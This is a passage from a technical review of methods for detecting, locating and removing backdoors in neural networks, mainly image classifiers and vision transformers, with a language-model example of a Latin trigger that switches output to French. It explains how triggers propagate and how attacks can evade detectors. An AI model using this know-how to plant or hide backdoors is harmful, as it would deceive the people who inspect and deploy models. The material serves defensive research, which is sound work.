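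FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned images in a patch-based attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, with 1.05% false alarms. TED did less well. Le and colleagues gave it 20 clean images per class and measured an AUROC of 84% for the patch version and 76% for an overlay version.

*TED-LaST* (June 2025) and *TED++* (October 2025) try to correct different weaknesses in TED. *TED-LaST* addresses attacks that distort the neighbour relations TED depends on. It fits a separate detector for each class, which can help if, for example, clean trucks normally reach rank 1 by layer 2 but clean birds only by layer 4. A truck prediction that reaches rank 1 at layer 4 is then suspicious, although a detector fitted to both classes together might accept it. *TED-LaST* also weights layers by their modularity, a measure of how clearly a set of points divides into groups. It needs a larger clean set of 200 images per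 class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

TED++, by Le and colleagues, is meant for defenders with very few clean images. It starts from the fact that a rank ignores absolute distance. Suppose clean bird images at some layer lie at most 4 units from their neighbours, while a poisoned plane image lies 7 units from the nearest bird and 9 from the nearest image of any other class. TED gives the plane the best possible rank, 1, even though it is unusually far from every bird.

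At each layer, TED++ estimates how closely the clean images of a class lie together and uses this to set the radius of a "tube" around the class. If an input lies outside the tube of its predicted class, TED++ replaces its rank with the worst possible one. With ten classes and five clean images of each, the poisoned plane's rank would change from 1 to 50.

Le and colleagues describe the radius inconsistently. Their main formula uses distances among the closest half of a class's clean images. With two images per class, half is a single image, so the radius is zero and almost every input falls outside it. Elsewhere they describe measuring from the input's nearest clean neighbour to that neighbour's own neighbours. This version also works with two images and is safer to implement.

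The table gives their AUROC results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with five clean images per class:

| Attack | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Blended overlay | 99.2 | 92.1 |
| WaNet | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| Input-aware | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Trojan | 62.9 | 94.2 |
| Patch that works on one class only | 68.6 | 100 |
| Varying trigger that works on one class only | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Suppressed separability, patch | 86.4 | 99.6 |
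| Suppressed separability, overlay | 62.3 | 93.1 |
| **Average** | 83.0 | 96.7 |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.5%, which is relative to TED's score and equals 13.7 percentage points. On traffic signs, the average rose from 90.7% to 95.8%. TED remained better for the ordinary overlay and for WaNet on CIFAR-10. The scores are consistent with test sets of only 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the largest gaps in the table could not.

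Even on Tiny-ImageNet, with five clean images for each of 200 classes, TED++ reached 96.0% against the patch version of the suppressed attack, compared with 58.5% for TED. A competing method, which amplifies the network's internal activations and tests how its predictions change, reached 99.9%. This method does not look for separate clusters, so suppressing them does not necessarily affect it.

### Reading a negative result

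Le and colleagues take their results as evidence that poisoned inputs inherently follow a different path, and that most layers still separate them even in attacks designed to prevent this. Their experiments don't establish the first claim. Qi and colleagues built their attacks to defeat earlier detectors, so detecting those attacks is little evidence that TED++ would detect one designed to evade it. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that TED would fail if poisoned inputs stayed within the normal neighbourhoods of the target class throughout the network. They tried three training objectives intended to hide poisoned inputs from TED, and it still detected all of them, but they only tested this on handwritten digits. A fourth test, which corrupted some training labels, reduced detection to 50%, but accuracy on the target class also fell to about 50%.

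A poisoned plane starts as a picture of a plane and ends with the output for a bird, so somewhere in the network its activations must shift from resembling those of planes to resembling those of birds. An attacker can't avoid this shift, but a detector can't always use it. Some clean birds also start out near the planes, for example when they are small shapes against a blue sky. If enough clean birds follow the same path, no threshold can catch the poisoned planes without also flagging those birds.

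A failed detection at one layer therefore shows only that this measure, with these reference images, did not distinguish poisoned from clean images there. The layer may still carry a trace of the trigger. For the all-to-all WaNet attack, for example, two-dimensional plots showed no clear separation in most layers, yet FLARE found 95.8% of the poisoned images by adding up small differences across layers. A failure across all layers is stronger evidence that the attack is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the model is clean.

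### Choosing between one layer and all

The data available often settle the choice. The table lists what each method requires, with clean-set sizes from the published tests:

| Method | What it checks | Clean images per class | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise feature analysis | Single inputs | About 30 to 100 | Three |
| FLARE | A whole training set | None | All up to a cutoff |
| TED | Single inputs | 20 to 200 | All or a sample |
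| *TED-LaST* | Single inputs | 200 | All, weighted |
| TED++ | Single inputs | 2 to 20 | All |

FLARE suits a defender who has the full training set but no trusted images, provided the network uses batch normalisation. TED++ is better suited to a defender who has a finished model and only a few clean images. Its average AUROC was still 88% when 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes had no clean images. All these methods need access to the network's activations, which Mo and colleagues list as a limitation of TED.

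Computing time and memory matter more for screening live inputs than for cleaning a dataset once. Training ResNet-18 took Hou and colleagues 1,365 seconds, and FLARE's extraction and clustering added 180 seconds. TED has to compare each new input with every reference image at every layer. For 200 small reference images, the activations of the 17 convolutional layers on ResNet-18's main path take up about 450 megabytes, compared with 7 megabytes for the last of these layers alone. The time and memory needed grow with the number of classes and the depth of the network. Sampling a quarter of the layers, spread from shallow to deep, is a reasonable first way to reduce both.

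A single layer is enough when the analyst knows roughly what attack to expect. For an all-to-one attack with a fixed patch, the layer of interest or even the last hidden layer may work very well. New detectors still use a single layer. *SCR* (2026), for example, selects one intermediate layer and uses trusted clean images to estimate what each training example's activation would be without poisoning. It then subtracts the estimate and looks for a consistent shift in what remains. When the labelling scheme is unknown, or the attack may be all-to-all or untargeted, the results for BadNets and WaNet are a reason to start with all layers.

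Someone who wants to locate the trigger, not only catch poisoned inputs, should also keep each layer's results separate. FLARE's joined vector mixes the layers, and FLARE drops the layers that separate ordinary classes, which may not be where the trigger appears. A plot of TED's ranks for poisoned and clean inputs shows the depths at which their paths diverge and meet again.

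## Testing which layers the backdoor depends on

A layer's activations can separate poisoned inputs from clean ones even if the layer does not contribute to the backdoor. Suppose a network has never trained on a poisoned image, and half of its test images are given a white patch. The network has no backdoor, but a simple classifier could identify the patched images from their pixels alone, and probably from the first layer's activations too. In a backdoored network, some of the changes that the trigger causes in earlier layers may likewise have no effect on later ones.

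A backdoor can also depend on a layer where a detector finds no sign of it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which a three-word Latin trigger switches the output from English to French. They trained classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activations. In many of the later layers, these classifiers labelled triggered inputs as English, yet corrupting the activation at the last position of the prompt in any of those layers disabled the trigger. The classifiers had missed a signal that the backdoor needed, though classifiers trained on triggered inputs might have done better.

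Testing dependence therefore requires an intervention.

### Ways to intervene

There are four common interventions:

- Replace a layer's weights with those of the same layer in a clean model.
- Remove neurons, usually by setting their outputs to zero.
- Remove the trigger direction from the activations, or subtract a fixed amount of it.
- Copy activations from one run of the network into another, which researchers call activation patching.

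Setting outputs to zero is simple but crude, because a neuron may rarely output zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for examining reward models, warns that this can push activations outside their normal range. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend patching in most situations, because the analyst can choose two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Patching suits backdoors well, since the same image with and without the trigger provides such a pair.

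### The recovery formula

Activation patching takes three runs. The first uses the input with the trigger, and the analyst saves its activations. The second uses a corrupted version, in which the trigger is missing or scrambled. The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with the saved one. The analyst then calculates how much of the trigger's effect has returned:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

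In this formula, "clean" means the undisturbed run with the trigger, not a run without it. Each of the three values measures the output of one run, often as a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class or word before converting the scores into probabilities. Kulumba and colleagues used the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words.

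In their model, the median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after they replaced the trigger with random noise. If patching one activation raises the difference to 2.3, the recovery is (2.3 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 3.2 / 6.4, or 50%. A recovery of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it restored the whole effect. Recovery can also fall outside this range. For example, it would be −17% if the patch lowered the difference to −2.0. The percentage also depends on how the analyst corrupts the trigger.

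For an image classifier, the analyst can measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the target class minus that of the original class. The attack success rate is less suitable for finding small contributions. If an intervention lowers the logit difference from 5.5 to 0.5, the classifier still predicts the target class and the attack success rate does not change, even though the target class has lost most of the lead the trigger gave it.

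### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying an activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the backdoor behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, the corrupted run's activation is copied into the triggered run instead. In a necessity test, the share of the trigger's effect that the intervention removes is 100% minus the recovery.

The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, both respond to the trigger:

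| What the backdoor requires | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Disable A alone in the triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Nothing happens | The backdoor fails |
| Either A or B | The backdoor works | Nothing happens |

An analyst who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that A plays no role.

Patching an entire layer often doesn't show which layers the backdoor depends on. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, copying one layer's full activation from the triggered run gives all later layers the same input they had in that run, so recovery is 100% whichever layer is patched. The test is informative only when the analyst copies part of the activation, such as a few filters, one token or one direction. Replacing weights avoids this problem because it changes how a layer processes its input.

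### Backdoor-critical layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, used weight replacement to test both necessity and sufficiency. The layers they call backdoor-critical are those whose weights the backdoor needs, whereas the critical layer of Jebreel and colleagues is where activations differ most. Their analysis has four steps:

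1. Train a network on clean data and save it.
2. Train a copy of it further on poisoned data until it learns the backdoor.
3. Replace one layer at a time in the backdoored copy with the saved clean layer, and record how far the attack success rate falls.
4. Starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, move backdoored layers into the clean network until its attack success rate reaches 95% of the backdoored copy's.

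Suppose a four-layer backdoored network has an attack success rate of 98%. Replacing layers 1 to 4 one at a time gives rates of 97%, 95%, 60% and 10%. Replacing layer 4 lowers the rate most, so layer 4 goes into the clean network first and produces a rate of 70%. Adding layer 3 raises this to 96%, which exceeds the threshold of 93.1%, so the analysis stops and lists layers 3 and 4 as critical.

In a five-layer convolutional network trained on small pictures of clothing, only the weights of one fully connected layer were critical to the backdoor. Replacing any other layer barely affected it, and moving this layer alone into the clean network made the backdoor work there.

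In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the critical share was 9% for fixed patterns, 7% for a photo filter and 41% for triggers that a generator network produced. These are percentages of the network's separate weight arrays, and each block has several. The 41% corresponds to 17 arrays and the 7% to three.

Deeper layers were more likely to be critical. In ResNet-18, Zhuang and colleagues found that the final layer was critical for all three pattern shapes they tested, but not for the photo filter. The critical layers also varied with the architecture and the dataset. Changing the network's random starting weights or moving the trigger within the clothing pictures made little difference. In BERT and DistilBERT, two transformer language models that classified film reviews, the final layer was not critical.

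The number of critical layers identified also depends partly on how the analyst trains the backdoored copy. For ResNet-18, it was four or five with a learning rate of 0.1. With a rate of 0.01, it was seven after 20 epochs and ten after 50.

The final layer is critical for the BadNets trigger, a fixed patch, even though the patch already has a consistent effect after the first convolution. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more because they combine simple features into complex ones. The result could also come from how they made the two networks. The backdoored copy inherits filters from the clean network, some of which probably already respond to a bright patch, so further training only has to connect that response to the target class. Replacing an early layer would then do little harm to the backdoor because the clean version passes on the patch's signal almost as well.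 The analysis finds the weights that poisoning had to change, but the trigger's signal may also pass through many layers that hardly changed.

The list of critical layers may not be the shortest possible. If either of two layers can support the backdoor without the other, replacing one at a time causes no drop, so both come late in the order. The fourth step may then add several unnecessary layers before it reaches one of them.

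### Do backdoors create shortcuts through the network?

A backdoor might also change how distant layers work together. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* ("trojaned" means backdoored), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for unusually strong links between shallow and deep layers. They trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits and gave the networks a mixture of clean and poisoned inputs.

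Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the activations of each pair of neurons across the inputs. A pair counts as strongly linked if the activations rise and fall together, even if no weight connects the neurons directly. They then joined neurons in order of correlation, starting with the strongest, and recorded when separate groups merged and how long loops of linked neurons lasted before further links filled them in.

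In the backdoored networks, groups merged at higher correlations on average and the longest-lasting loop persisted longer. Both differences were statistically significant at the 99% level. Zheng and colleagues also found that the most persistent loops in these networks often contained a link between a shallow and a deep layer. They interpret this link as a shortcut from detecting the trigger to changing the prediction.

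Their follow-up analysis gives weaker support for the idea that shortcuts are a general feature of backdoors. They measured each link's length by the number of layers between its neurons. Among the 500 most persistent loops in each network, the longest links were longer on average in backdoored networks (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had markedly long ones.

Correlation also doesn't show that a signal skips the layers in between. If a shallow neuron and a deep neuron for the target class both output 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, they correlate perfectly even if the signal passes through every intermediate layer. The follow-up used only poisoned inputs, so the presence or absence of the trigger can't be the cause, but differences in how strongly each input activates the trigger detector could have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues did not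 cut the links to see whether the backdoor failed.

The correlations are still useful for detecting backdoored networks. Zheng and colleagues summarised each network by 12 features of its groups and loops, and trained a classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored. This detector needed no poisoned inputs, only clean images with randomly altered pixels:

| Dataset and network | Detection accuracy | AUROC |
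|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 85% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet-18 | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 84% | 93% |
| Competition traffic signs, ResNet | 77% | 87% |
| Competition traffic signs, DenseNet | 62% | 69% |

The first four rows come from collections of 120 to 140 networks, half of them backdoored. Each test used only a fifth of a collection, so classifying a single network differently changes the accuracy by about four percentage points. Zheng and colleagues did, however, average over five repetitions. The lower results on the competition networks suggest that the method may be less reliable on models trained by others.

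### Subtracting the trigger's effect

In a method they call FIRE, Ahlers and colleagues subtracted the average displacement caused by the trigger from the activations of poisoned inputs. If the network then returns the original class, the backdoor depended on that displacement at that layer. This result is stronger evidence than a drop in attack success rate, because a network that the intervention had only damaged would rarely return the correct class.

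The table shows the best result for six attacks on German traffic signs with an 18-layer network. BPP reduces the number of colours in an image, and FTrojan changes its frequencies. All accuracies are percentages:

| Attack | Accuracy on poisoned inputs, before | After subtraction | Accuracy on clean inputs | Best place to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.7 | 96.5 | 96.1 | After block 2 |
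| Blended overlay | 0.3 | 95.6 | 97.1 | After first convolution |
| FTrojan | 0.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | After first convolution |
| BPP | 0.2 | 85.0 | 96.8 | After block 2 |
| WaNet | 7.1 | 96.1 | 96.8 | After block 2 |
| Input-aware | 6.2 | 84.1 | 97.5 | After block 4 |

On CIFAR-10, the best place for the subtraction was the same for every attack in the table except BadNets, in both an 18-layer and a 34-layer network. Ahlers and colleagues tested 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. In ten of them, the best subtraction brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

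The best place to repair an input is often earlier than the layer that Jebreel and colleagues call critical. Ahlers and colleagues suggest subtracting the trigger's shift at the earliest depth where it is consistent across inputs. Subtraction can fail even at a layer the backdoor depends on, if the trigger does not yet shift inputs in a consistent direction there.

These results require a known trigger. Ahlers and colleagues built a version for deployed models that needs only 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another detector has flagged. It estimates the displacement from the difference between the average flagged input and the average clean one. It also uses how activations change when it blurs a flagged input and alters its colours. By the tenth poisoned input, accuracy was between 42% and 89%, depending on the attack and network. The method tries the layers from shallow to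 deep and accepts the first subtraction that changes the prediction, so it can stop at a wrong class.

### Reconstructing the effect without the trigger

The 2025 method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* works at the last layer before the classifier and doesn't require any poisoned inputs. For each class k, it looks for the smallest vector s that moves every clean reference image into that class when added to its activation:

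minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(aᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Here aᵢ is the activation of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Suppose a network classifies an image as "bird" if one coordinate is positive and as "plane" if it is negative. If three planes have the values −1, −2 and −3, the shortest vector that moves them all to the border or past it has length 3.

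Backdoor training tends to pull the border of the target class closer to the other classes, so an unusually short vector is enough to cross it. On CIFAR-10, this vector was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes, while the shortest vector in a clean network was only 1.48 shorter. The cutoff for flagging a backdoor was 2 standard deviations below average for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where the shortest vector in a clean network was already 2.45 below.

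The method then retrains the network to classify each clean image correctly both with and without this vector added. The defender needs clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over six attacks, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7 | 2.4 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
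| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5 | 1.7 | 92.2 | 89.4 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 99.0 | 2.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 |

The weakest result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was for BadNets, where the attack still succeeded on 10.9% of poisoned inputs.

These numbers do not show that the backdoor is in the last hidden layer. The researchers chose that layer because the effects of all earlier layers accumulate there. The retraining can also change weights anywhere in the network.

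### Damage that looks like removal

An intervention that badly damages a network usually stops the backdoor too. The same 2025 experiments included ANP, which removes neurons sensitive to adversarial noise. In a ResNet-50 with a BadNets backdoor, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 4.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 15.4%, not far above guessing.

A ruined network can also make the backdoor seem stronger. ANP reduced the success rate of a WaNet backdoor in ResNet-50 to 0%, but clean accuracy was 12.4%. After CLP, another pruning method, which targets neurons with large weights, a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10.2%. Both networks probably assigned nearly every image to one class, which was the target class only in the second case.

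Combining the two measures into one score can hide the damage. The researchers used a score equal to

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

An unmodified network gets a combined score of 50%, so the 59.8% for the ResNet-50 that ANP ruined looks like an improvement. It is safer to report attack success and clean accuracy separately.

Logit differences can mislead in a similar way, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. In the earlier example, the corrupted run had a difference of −0.9. A patch that scrambled the output until French and English words scored equally would raise the difference to 0. This would count as a 14% recovery even though the patch restored nothing. Checking the individual logits would reveal the problem. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position of the prompt could turn the output into nonsense, so the trigger's failure there was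 partly a side effect of wider damage.

### Redundant paths

Redundancy sometimes appears only during an intervention, when disabling one part of the network causes another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a component normally adds 4 to the logit difference and a backup replaces 2.8 of it, removing the component lowers the difference by only 1.2.

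Disabling parts in groups or testing whether each part is sufficient on its own can reveal this redundancy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends combining patching with removal, repeating the tests on new groups of inputs and patching unrelated activations as a control. If patching unrelated activations has the same effect, that effect probably comes from a general disturbance to the network.

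### Clean models that differ in other ways

Replacing weights requires a clean model whose features are arranged like those of the backdoored one. Two networks trained separately on the same data can perform equally well but arrange their features differently. Suppose the first layer of one network outputs (edges, colour) and that of the other outputs (colour, edges). Swapping the first layers would give each second layer its inputs in the wrong order. This may break ordinary classification as well as the backdoor.

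Zhuang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the backdoored network from a copy of the clean one, so both began with the same features. But the backdoored copy trained for longer, and its weights may have changed for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A fairer donor would be a second copy of the clean network, trained for equally long on clean data. The analyst could also swap layers between the two clean networks to see how much ordinary accuracy changes when neither has a backdoor.

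A defender who has received a finished model rarely has such a twin. Retraining the suspect model on trusted data can produce a close substitute, but may leave part of the backdoor in place. A donor layer that still carries that part would make the layer it replaces look unimportant.

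## Tracing the trigger through a vision transformer

Removing a single direction from a suspect network's weights does not require a clean counterpart of the network, as replacing layers does, but the analyst has to know the trigger to find the direction. Karayalçin and colleagues removed such a direction from vision transformers and then followed the trigger from layer to layer. In these networks, a faint warp reaches the token that decides the prediction earlier than a visible patch does. This seems to contradict the results from convolutional networks, where the patch appears first.

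### Tokens, [CLS] and the residual stream

The main network, ViT-B-16, cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In its standard form, it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 image tokens. With the [CLS] token, there are 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

Twelve blocks then update the tokens. In each block, an attention step lets every token collect information from the others, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the residual stream, where these stay available to later blocks unless one of them cancels them out.

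The [CLS] token starts with the same value for every image, so information about the trigger can reach it only through attention. The image tokens come directly from the pixels, so they can differ between images from the start.

### Finding and using the trigger direction

The trigger direction at layer l is the average paired displacement over n images:

rₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ [fₗ(T(xᵢ)) − fₗ(xᵢ)].

Karayalçin and colleagues calculated it once for the [CLS] token alone, which gives 768 numbers, and once for all 197 tokens joined together, which gives 197 × 768 = 151,296. The longer vector can hold a different change for each part of the image.

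The paper also subtracts rₗ from poisoned images and counts how many return to their original class. Both this and adding rₗ to clean images to see how many switch to the target class are called steering. To report one steering result per model, the paper adds the two success rates at each layer and picks the layer where the total rises most from the layer before. If the totals at layers 4 to 7 are 20, 35, 110 and 130 percentage points, it picks layer 6.

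Removing the direction from the weights, known as weight orthogonalization, means replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W − r rᵀW,

where r has length 1. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix would have written (2, 1). The part of this along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the new matrix writes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. The length matters because the part that remains along r is 1 − ‖r‖² times the original. With a vector of length 2, the formula would reverse that part and triple it. Each matrix writes vectors the size of one token, so r has to be that size too, and the joined vector for all tokens would not fit.

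Steering shifts every input by the same amount, whereas orthogonalization removes everything along r, including anything that clean images normally have there.

### Results for 33 models

The 48 models came from *BackdoorBench* and covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. All three datasets had models with WaNet, SSBA and TrojanNN, a patch-based attack. Both CIFAR datasets also had models with BadNets, the blended overlay and BPP, and CIFAR-100 had input-aware triggers as well. The averages include only the 33 models in which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

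The table shows the effect of removing the direction from the weights, in per cent:

| Dataset | Models | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After | Poisoned images returned to original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
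| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

The high figure for CIFAR-100 comes from the blended overlay, which at 5% poisoning still succeeded on 53.9% of images after the removal. In every other case, the success rate fell below 5%. The overlay changes different parts of the image in different ways, so one direction may not capture all of it, but that would not explain why the removal worked on CIFAR-10.

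Steering was less effective. Adding the direction to all tokens at the chosen layer sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it returned 53.8% of poisoned images to their original class. Steering only the [CLS] token lowered these rates to 67.6% and 21.3%. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, so better results may be possible.

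Every attack in the study changed the labels of poisoned images to a single target class. The study did not test whether one direction is enough for an all-to-all attack, where the same direction would have to lead to different labels for different images.

### What happens to the target class

Clean accuracy barely changes on average, but this hides damage to one class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a network could fail on an entire class and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The next table covers the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning. The last two columns show the share of clean images from the target class that the network recognised. All figures are percentages:

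| Attack | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After | Target class recognised, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
| Blended overlay | 99.5 | 53.9 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
| BPP | 98.2 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 73 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 90 | 0 |

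After the removal, the TrojanNN model misclassified every clean image of the target class. The direction therefore seems to contain some of what the network uses to recognise that class, as one would expect when the network assigns every poisoned image to it. A network that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero even if it still detects the trigger.

The share of poisoned images that return to their original class is better evidence. For the TrojanNN model it rose from 0.3% to 55.7%, so the removal did more than block one output. For BadNets it rose to 80.7%, close to the clean accuracy of 81.8%. The trigger distorts the image, which may explain part of any remaining gap. The damage to the target class also varies by dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, recognition of the target class fell only from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 70% for WaNet.

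### Where each trigger appears

Steering at one layer at a time shows a clear difference between the image tokens and [CLS]. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended overlay, adding the direction to all tokens works best in the earliest layers, before the network has combined information from different parts of the image. In the blended attack, for example, a token near the cartoon's ear contains a different piece of the trigger from a token near its nose, and the joined vector gives each token the right piece. For WaNet, BPP and input-aware triggers, whose pixel changes depend on the image, adding one fixed vector in the early layers does not achieve the normal attack success rate.

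Steering [CLS] alone has almost no effect in the early layers. Its success rate then rises sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depends on the attack. For SSBA, the rise begins at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets, about halfway through the network. The curves look similar at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The other attacks are also consistent across datasets, so the type of trigger seems to matter more than the images or the number of poisoned examples.

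WaNet, SSBA and BPP reach [CLS] earlier than the fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect their slight distortions in each token separately, whereas for a fixed trigger it must detect particular features at particular positions. This could matter because, if [CLS] attended equally to all 196 image tokens, a signal of strength 1 in a single token would contribute only about 0.005, while the same signal in every token would contribute 1. The network therefore has to learn to focus attention on a small patch to detect it. The blended overlay covers the whole image but does not produce the same signal in every token, which would explain why it also arrives late.

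The same pattern appeared in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning. Swin has no [CLS] token, so the researchers used the average of its tokens instead. For BadNets, steering [CLS] or the average worked only in the last few layers. For WaNet, it began to work around the middle layers, while steering all tokens began to work a few layers in.

### Undoing the trigger with small perturbations

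Another experiment in the same study supports this order without steering. The researchers added adversarial perturbations, which are imperceptible changes computed to alter the prediction, to poisoned images. Many of these images returned to their original class. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the perturbation's change to [CLS] and the trigger direction at the same layer. A value near −1 means that the perturbation reversed the trigger's effect there.

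These are the average values for CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning, for images that returned to their original class:

| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.78 |
| SSBA | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.95 |
| BPP | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| Blended overlay | −0.21 | −0.64 | −0.96 |
| TrojanNN | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.81 |
| BadNets | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.85 |

The three stealthy triggers already have strongly negative values at layer 6, while BadNets does not until layer 10. The differences at layers 6 and 8 are more informative about the trigger itself than the values near the output, where changing the prediction back to the original class should reverse much of the change in [CLS] anyway. For SSBA, part of the effect occurs even without the trigger, since perturbations of clean images also had a cosine of about −0.3 with the SSBA direction at layer 8.

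Perturbing clean CIFAR-100 images produces the same rise for WaNet. With 10% poisoning, the average cosine similarity with the WaNet direction jumped from 0.08 at layer 5 to 0.68 at layer 6 among images that the perturbation sent to the target class. For BadNets, it was 0.05 at layer 6 and only 0.29 at layer 11. A small perturbation can apparently imitate a faint warp more easily than it can imitate a visible patch.

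### What attention shows

Information reaches [CLS] only through attention, so the attention weights offer another way to trace the trigger. Each block has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much [CLS] takes from each image token. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared these heads on clean and poisoned images. On a clean image, the heads usually attend to different places. A conspicuous patch makes nearly all of them attend to the same place, while a faint overlay affects some heads much more than others.

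The detector's first score is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of each pair of heads. Suppose an image has three tokens, and two heads have the patterns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.26. If a trigger in the second token changes both patterns to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity rises to 1. The second score measures how much the heads differ in how narrowly they focus. The detector takes the highest value of each score over all layers. It flags an image if either value is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

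With 128 such images, the detector found every input poisoned by BadCLIP, a patch-based attack on the image-and-text model CLIP, with a false alarm rate of 0.17%. It also found 96% of the inputs poisoned by BadVision, an overlay attack on the image encoder of a multimodal chatbot, with a false alarm rate of 3%. The first score alone was enough to detect the BadCLIP inputs but found none of the BadVision inputs.

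In the plots for these two attacks, both scores tended to peak in the deeper layers, which fits the late arrival of patches in [CLS]. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) similarly found that a BadNets backdoor changed what attention heads respond to, mainly in layers 20 to 23 of a larger transformer.

However, disturbed attention does not show where the backdoor is stored. Huang and colleagues also tested TrojViT, an attack that changes only the final classifier, not the image encoder. Their detector still identified 90.8% of the attack's poisoned inputs from the encoder's attention, because the trigger attracts attention even when the encoder has no backdoor.

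### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

If a backdoor reaches [CLS] early, the early layers may contain weights that push directly towards the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For each class k, the final classifier has a vector cₖ, and the residual stream favours the class when it points along cₖ. The product cₖᵀW shows how strongly each column of an early matrix W pushes in that direction. The detector collects the large entries, those with an absolute value above a threshold t, over the first few layers and combines them into a score for the class. (The text describes adding these values up, while the printed formula only counts them, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose.)

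The detector then compares the highest score with the second highest:

Z = (highest − second highest) / max(standard deviation of the scores without the highest, t).

If the top two classes score 12 and 3, the standard deviation is 1.5 and t is less than 1.5, then Z = (12 − 3) / 1.5 = 6. This model is suspect because Z is above the threshold of 3.

WaNet and BPP were easy to detect, and for WaNet the correct class stood out across many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often borderline. The method did not work at all for patch triggers such as TrojanNN, which is consistent with their late appearance in [CLS]. The check takes about a minute per model and needs neither images nor knowledge of the trigger. However, the researchers report no false alarm rate for clean models, and they expect that an attacker who controls the training could avoid detection fairly easily.

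### Comparison with convolutional networks

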